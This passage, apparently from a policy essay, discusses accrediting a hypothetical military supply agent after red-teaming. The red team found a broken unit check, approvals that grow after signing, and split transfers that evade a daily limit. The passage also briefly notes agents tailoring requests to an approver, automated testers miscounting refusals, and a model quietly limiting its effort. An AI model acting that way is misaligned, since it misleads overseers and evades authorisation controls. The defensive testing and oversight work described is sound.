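Britain's Ministry of Defence began to move away from accreditation in 2023, when it adopted Secure by Design. Under this approach, the senior owner of a project is responsible for its cyber risk throughout its life, and no separate accreditor signs off the project at the end. JSP 936, the ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, adds duties to assess and manage the risks of AI systems from design to disposal.

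A British team that found the supply agent's faults would report them to the accountable person, who also wants the project to succeed. That person can order a repair quickly, but has a reason to play down a fault that would delay delivery. The US military separates responsibility for security from responsibility for delivery, as Carroll explains, so that cost and schedule do not override security. Britain therefore needs independent testers at least as much as the US does.

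Australia's procedure is closer to the American one. Under the Australian Signals Directorate's Information Security Manual, an assessor reports on the controls and an authorising officer decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The officer can approve the system, refuse it, or approve it with constraints, such as fewer functions or an end date. For top-secret systems, the authorising officer is the head of the directorate or a delegate. For most others, it is the organisation's own chief information security officer or a delegate. The supply agent's faults would be handled much as they would in the United States.

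### From a test result to a claim

None of these procedures specifies how far results from a test network can support a decision about a live network. The question is pressing because agents are moving towards use in command posts. In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, whose agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised rigorous testing.

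In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. Testers assume, for example, that they can define the limits of what the system may do, that it will stay the same after the test, that tested components predict how the assembled system behaves, and that people can supervise it.

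They recommend presenting the results as an assurance case, which consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects them. The argument is the weak part for agents. For the supply agent, a broad case would look like this:

- Claim: the agent will not move stock without proper permission.
- Evidence: the software refused every forbidden transfer in the test.
- Argument: the agent will behave in service as it did in the test.

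Even if the test evidence is accurate, the argument that it applies to the live network fails if that network has other roles, another route to the database or a newer version of the software. It would be easier to defend a narrower claim, such as that this version of the transfer service refuses transfers for units the requester does not serve, on the routes the red team tried. The argument would then be that the brigade has installed the same version, with the same rules and routes, and someone could check that in a day.

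Richard and colleagues believe that four kinds of narrow claim remain possible if the methods for testing them mature. A claim may cover a limited set of tasks and conditions, the correctness of a whole sequence of steps, rules that software enforces while the agent runs, or how much the agent's behaviour varies between runs. Authorisation controls fit well under claims about enforced rules. Test results for these controls are also easier to apply to the system in service than results about the model, as long as the configuration stays the same.

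Some evidence can only come from using the agent in the field. Richard and colleagues therefore treat the decision to field an agent as a continuing one, with conditions under which each piece of evidence expires and an owner for each remaining uncertainty. They did not test any agents. They also left open how to test whether people can supervise agents effectively, so their proposals give little help in judging whether a tired logistics officer would notice a change from one generator to four.

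### Three findings and four possible decisions

The red team confirmed that the supply agent has a broken unit check, lets transfers grow after approval, and lets requesters split them to avoid the daily limit. The official can refuse the agent, wait for a repair and retest, approve it with conditions, or approve it with fewer rights. DoD lets an official approve a system with a serious finding that nobody can fix before deployment only if a written justification notes the risk.

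A condition is useful only if it relies on a control that works. Approving the agent on condition that an officer confirms every transfer would give false reassurance, because the approval step is broken and the stock would remain unprotected. The following decisions do not rely on any control that failed.

| Finding | Decision | Limit until a repair passes the retest |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk can move another battalion's stock | Fix and retest before the agent makes any transfers | The agent may only look up stock |
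| An approved transfer can grow | Reduce the agent's rights | The agent may not submit transfers above $10,000 |
| Split transfers avoid the daily limit | Approve with a condition | Each requester may make one transfer a day through the agent |

The developers have to repair the unit check first, because any clerk can get past it with a plain request and no other control would stop her. Until then, the agent can still save clerks time by finding stock, and they can submit the transfers themselves. Once the repair passes testing, the agent may start making small transfers.

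The limit of one transfer a day works because the software already holds any single transfer above $10,000. One small transfer cannot exceed the daily limit, and any further request that day can go to a logistics officer outside the agent. The new limit is itself a control, so the red team has to attack it too, for example by submitting two transfers at the same moment to see whether both get through.

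An owner who reduces the agent's rights by removing a tool also has to make its database account read-only for the first stage. Otherwise, anyone who obtains the account's password could still change stock directly. If the headquarters that runs the database cannot provide a read-only account, the official has a good reason to refuse the agent altogether.

The official should also consider the faults together. The developers might rate the growing approval as moderate because it first needs an officer's signature, but it is more serious when combined with the broken unit check.

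This sequence resembles the phased deployment that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend in the five-nation guidance. They want organisations to increase an agent's access and independence step by step, using continuous evaluation to decide when to extend or withdraw them. They advise penetration tests and red-team exercises aimed specifically at agent behaviour, regular assessments of whether the agent can get past its safeguards, and regular third-party reviews of systems with high privileges. They also want owners to be able to roll an agent back to an earlier version known to work. For the official, the practical test is how quickly the owner can withdraw a right, because granting it on a trial basis is much riskier if withdrawal takes a week.

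### The plan of action and milestones

Once the official approves the agent with known weaknesses, the plan of action and milestones records what the owner has promised. DoD requires owners to use the plan for risks that remain after they deviate from the standard controls, and for gaps in the evidence. A system that skipped steps in the process or lacks an adequate body of evidence may receive only a limited approval with conditions.

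A useful entry tells the official what happens if the repair is late. The entry for the growing approval might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weakness | The software accepts an approval for a larger transfer than the officer saw |
| Responsible person | The system owner, with a named engineer at the vendor |
| Interim limit | The agent cannot submit transfers above $10,000 |
| Date | 60 days after approval |
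| Evidence needed to close the entry | The red team repeats the attack and its variations, and the software refuses them all |
| If the date passes | The limit stays, and the official reviews the approval |

The evidence for closing an entry matters most. If the developers can close it by declaring the fault fixed, the people who missed the fault will be judging the repair, and most of the benefit of independent testing will be lost. The red team should decide whether the fault is gone, though it need not repeat its whole test.

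A late repair is less dangerous when the interim limit is strict. A delay only inconveniences the brigade if the agent cannot submit large transfers, but attackers can still exploit the fault if the entry is only an instruction to staff to "monitor large transfers". An official can avoid much argument by withholding the right by default and granting it when the evidence arrives.

### Changes that should reopen the decision

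The red team tested one version of the agent, with a particular set of tools, connections, roles and data. A change to any of these can weaken some of the evidence, but rarely all of it, so the official can ask for a retest limited to what the change affects.

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | Rates for planted text and the behaviour of officers who read the model's explanations | Tests with the real model, since the scripted results still stand |
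| A new tool | The claim that no permitted combination of calls does serious harm | The full set of attacks on that tool, and sequences that combine it with the old ones |
| A new connection | The system boundary and the assumptions about outside systems | Forged messages, stolen credentials and loss of the link |
| A new role | The rules on who may do what | Requests at the edges of the role, and cases where one person holds two roles |
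| New data | The system's category and the places where an attacker can plant text | Tests with the new material, and a review of what the agent can infer from it |

Relaxing a limit belongs on the same list. Raising the daily limit from $10,000 to $50,000 changes only one number in the rules, and the software would still enforce it correctly. But the most damage 40 hostile sessions could do in a day would rise from the $400,000 that the official accepted to $2 million.

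DoD treats new models more leniently than most other changes. Adding one to an accredited system typically does not require a new accreditation decision, though the team must assess the model and the official has the final say. DoD also says the system should need a new accreditation if its risk changes. This leniency seems sensible when the controls are sound, because they are supposed to hold whatever the model proposes, but less so when the official accepted that the rules permit some harmful calls because they relied on the model not to make them.

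Owners have to report significant changes, but Carroll points out that nobody has defined "significant" precisely. She says a programme manager can either install an update and ask for forgiveness later, or hold back repairs that troops need until an overworked official has time to review them. An official can remove much of the doubt by listing the significant changes in the approval, along with the retest each one requires.

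A list of changes will still miss those that happen without anyone altering the agent. Richard and colleagues note that an agent that keeps a memory between sessions is not the same system a week later, even if its owner has declared no change. The supply agent might record in its memory that a certain sergeant "usually approves these" and start phrasing its requests to suit. The official can set an expiry date for evidence about such behaviour, or require the owner to clear the memory regularly. The memory should not affect the software's checks, provided they take no facts from it.

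### Continuous accreditation and other people's approvals

If the vendor supplied a new version each month and the red team spent two weeks testing each one, the supply agent alone would occupy the team for 24 weeks a year. The department has tried to avoid this kind of burden through continuous accreditation and reuse of existing approvals.

The Air Force's software unit Kessel Run obtained a continuous accreditation in 2018. According to Carroll, the official approved the unit's process for building and testing software, so updates no longer needed separate approvals. In 2024, DoD set department-wide criteria for continuous accreditation, which require continuous monitoring, active cyber defence, and development practices that build in security. When DoD issued the guide in July 2025, it had not yet defined further criteria for AI systems. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW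 Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense*, Shery Thomas, a Navy technology official, thinks the biggest hurdle is getting people to stop thinking in three-year approvals.

Continuous accreditation suits changes that automated tests can check. If the developers rewrite the transfer service but keep the same rules, they can rerun the red team's scripts overnight and install the new version only if it refuses everything the old one refused. If they add a new tool, the scripts would all pass because none of them attack it. Someone first has to decide what the tool may do and then try to break that rule. Under a continuous approval, the owner could therefore install ordinary updates without going back to the official, but not changes that give the agent new rights.

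Reusing another body's approval raises a similar difficulty. Suppose a second brigade wants the supply agent. Its official could accept the red team's finding that the repaired transfer service compares the clerk's unit with the unit on the transfer, as long as the version and settings match. But the second brigade has its own register of roles, and perhaps a dozen clerks who each serve two battalions. Its stock database may also accept commands that the first brigade's database refuses. The official would need a new but much smaller test to cover these differences.

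DoD's current rules also require a second official to check that the evidence meets the needs of the new use. The administration wants this process to go faster. According to Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), the department's chief AI office is to work with its chief information officer on rapid reuse of approvals.

Carroll found that reuse often fails because officials demand different controls and paperwork even for similar systems, struggle to find and interpret one another's packages, and have little incentive to trust them. She proposes a "presumption of adequacy", under which any one military or intelligence official could approve a system for use across all the services, provided it belongs to a defined class and meets published critical controls. Officials would have to argue for exceptions, such as nuclear command and control,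 and automated testing would continue after deployment.

This would remove much pointless repetition. Carroll notes that programs built for an approved platform can inherit more than 80 per cent of their required controls from it. Testing the same firewall for every brigade adds little. But the checks that the red team broke would almost certainly not be among the inherited controls, because they depend on the agent's own rules and the brigade's own roles. Carroll also explains that accreditation covers people, processes and technology working together on a particular mission. That reasoning justifies a presumption in favour of the supply agent's software, but not in favour of another brigade's register of rights.

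### The dispute over speed

The case for faster approvals is that waiting does harm. Carroll, a Space Force major when she wrote the brief, quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because critical software fixes were waiting for accreditation. She also cites a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, some of which took as long as 36 months. Officials may have hundreds of systems to review and only a handful of staff. They are held responsible for a breach but not for a delay, so asking for another document is safer for them personally. Delay is also a security problem, because an update awaiting approval may fix a known fault.

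The evidence for these claims is uneven. The officer's account is one person's belief about one set of events. Carroll looked for baseline figures on how long approvals take and found none, so she relied on documents and interviews with people who had been through the process. Her description of officials' incentives is persuasive, but we cannot say how much time any particular reform would save.

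The Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers to the department, took the argument furthest in January 2025. It wanted the military to adopt commercial technology at the pace and scale of its adversaries. As Carroll describes the proposal, vendors would skip the compliance requirements before approval, compete on performance, and pay if something went wrong. Small companies could enter the market without spending years on paperwork, and vendors would have a strong reason to look for faults they expected to pay for.

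Carroll rejects the proposal for military and intelligence systems because a financial penalty cannot undo the loss of secrets or a failed mission. If a hostile message led the supply agent to cancel a fuel delivery, a fine paid two years later would not get the brigade its fuel when it was needed. Liability also requires proof of who was at fault. If the log shows only the agent's service account, the vendor can blame the clerk, the model's supplier or the headquarters that runs the database. The proposal therefore depends on at least one control, adequate logging, that it would let vendors leave untested.

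Her alternative keeps an initial assessment but shortens it. A system would first have to meet a published set of critical controls. Automated AI red teams would then attack it throughout its life, replacing a checklist for the remaining controls. Whether the supply agent's three worst faults would surface before deployment depends on which controls count as critical. They would if the list included checking each requester's rights and tying approvals to exact actions, but not if it covered only encryption, patching and passwords.

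Automated testers add further uncertainty because some have counted a refusal as a success, and at least one model has limited its effort on such work without disclosing it. Carroll acknowledges that these testers can be inaccurate and that people may trust them too readily. She replies that the present system has comparable faults, because many assessors complete checklists for technology they do not understand. Her reply is a good argument for adding automated tests and training assessors to question the results, but a weaker one for relying on the tests alone to decide whether an agent's permissions are enforced.

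Carroll's own account suggests that testing takes up less of the process than both sides tend to assume. For a system seeking its first accreditation, she finds that a disproportionate share of the time goes on early stages such as finding an official with the right authority, learning what that official wants, and agreeing on the category and controls. In her worked example, the assessment takes about a month and the finished package then waits for several more. Her timeline is illustrative, but if it is roughly right, cancelling a two-week penetration test would barely shorten the process. Publishing each official's requirements, as she also recommends, would probably save more time, and the red team would learn earlier what to attack.

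Section 1521 of Congress's defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 sets mandatory timelines for accreditation, gives programmes a way to appeal against delays, and requires officials to justify those delays in writing. A delay may be hard to justify if the official is waiting for more paperwork, but an official waiting for a retest of the supply agent can write that a clerk moved another battalion's stock with a single request, and attach the steps to reproduce it.
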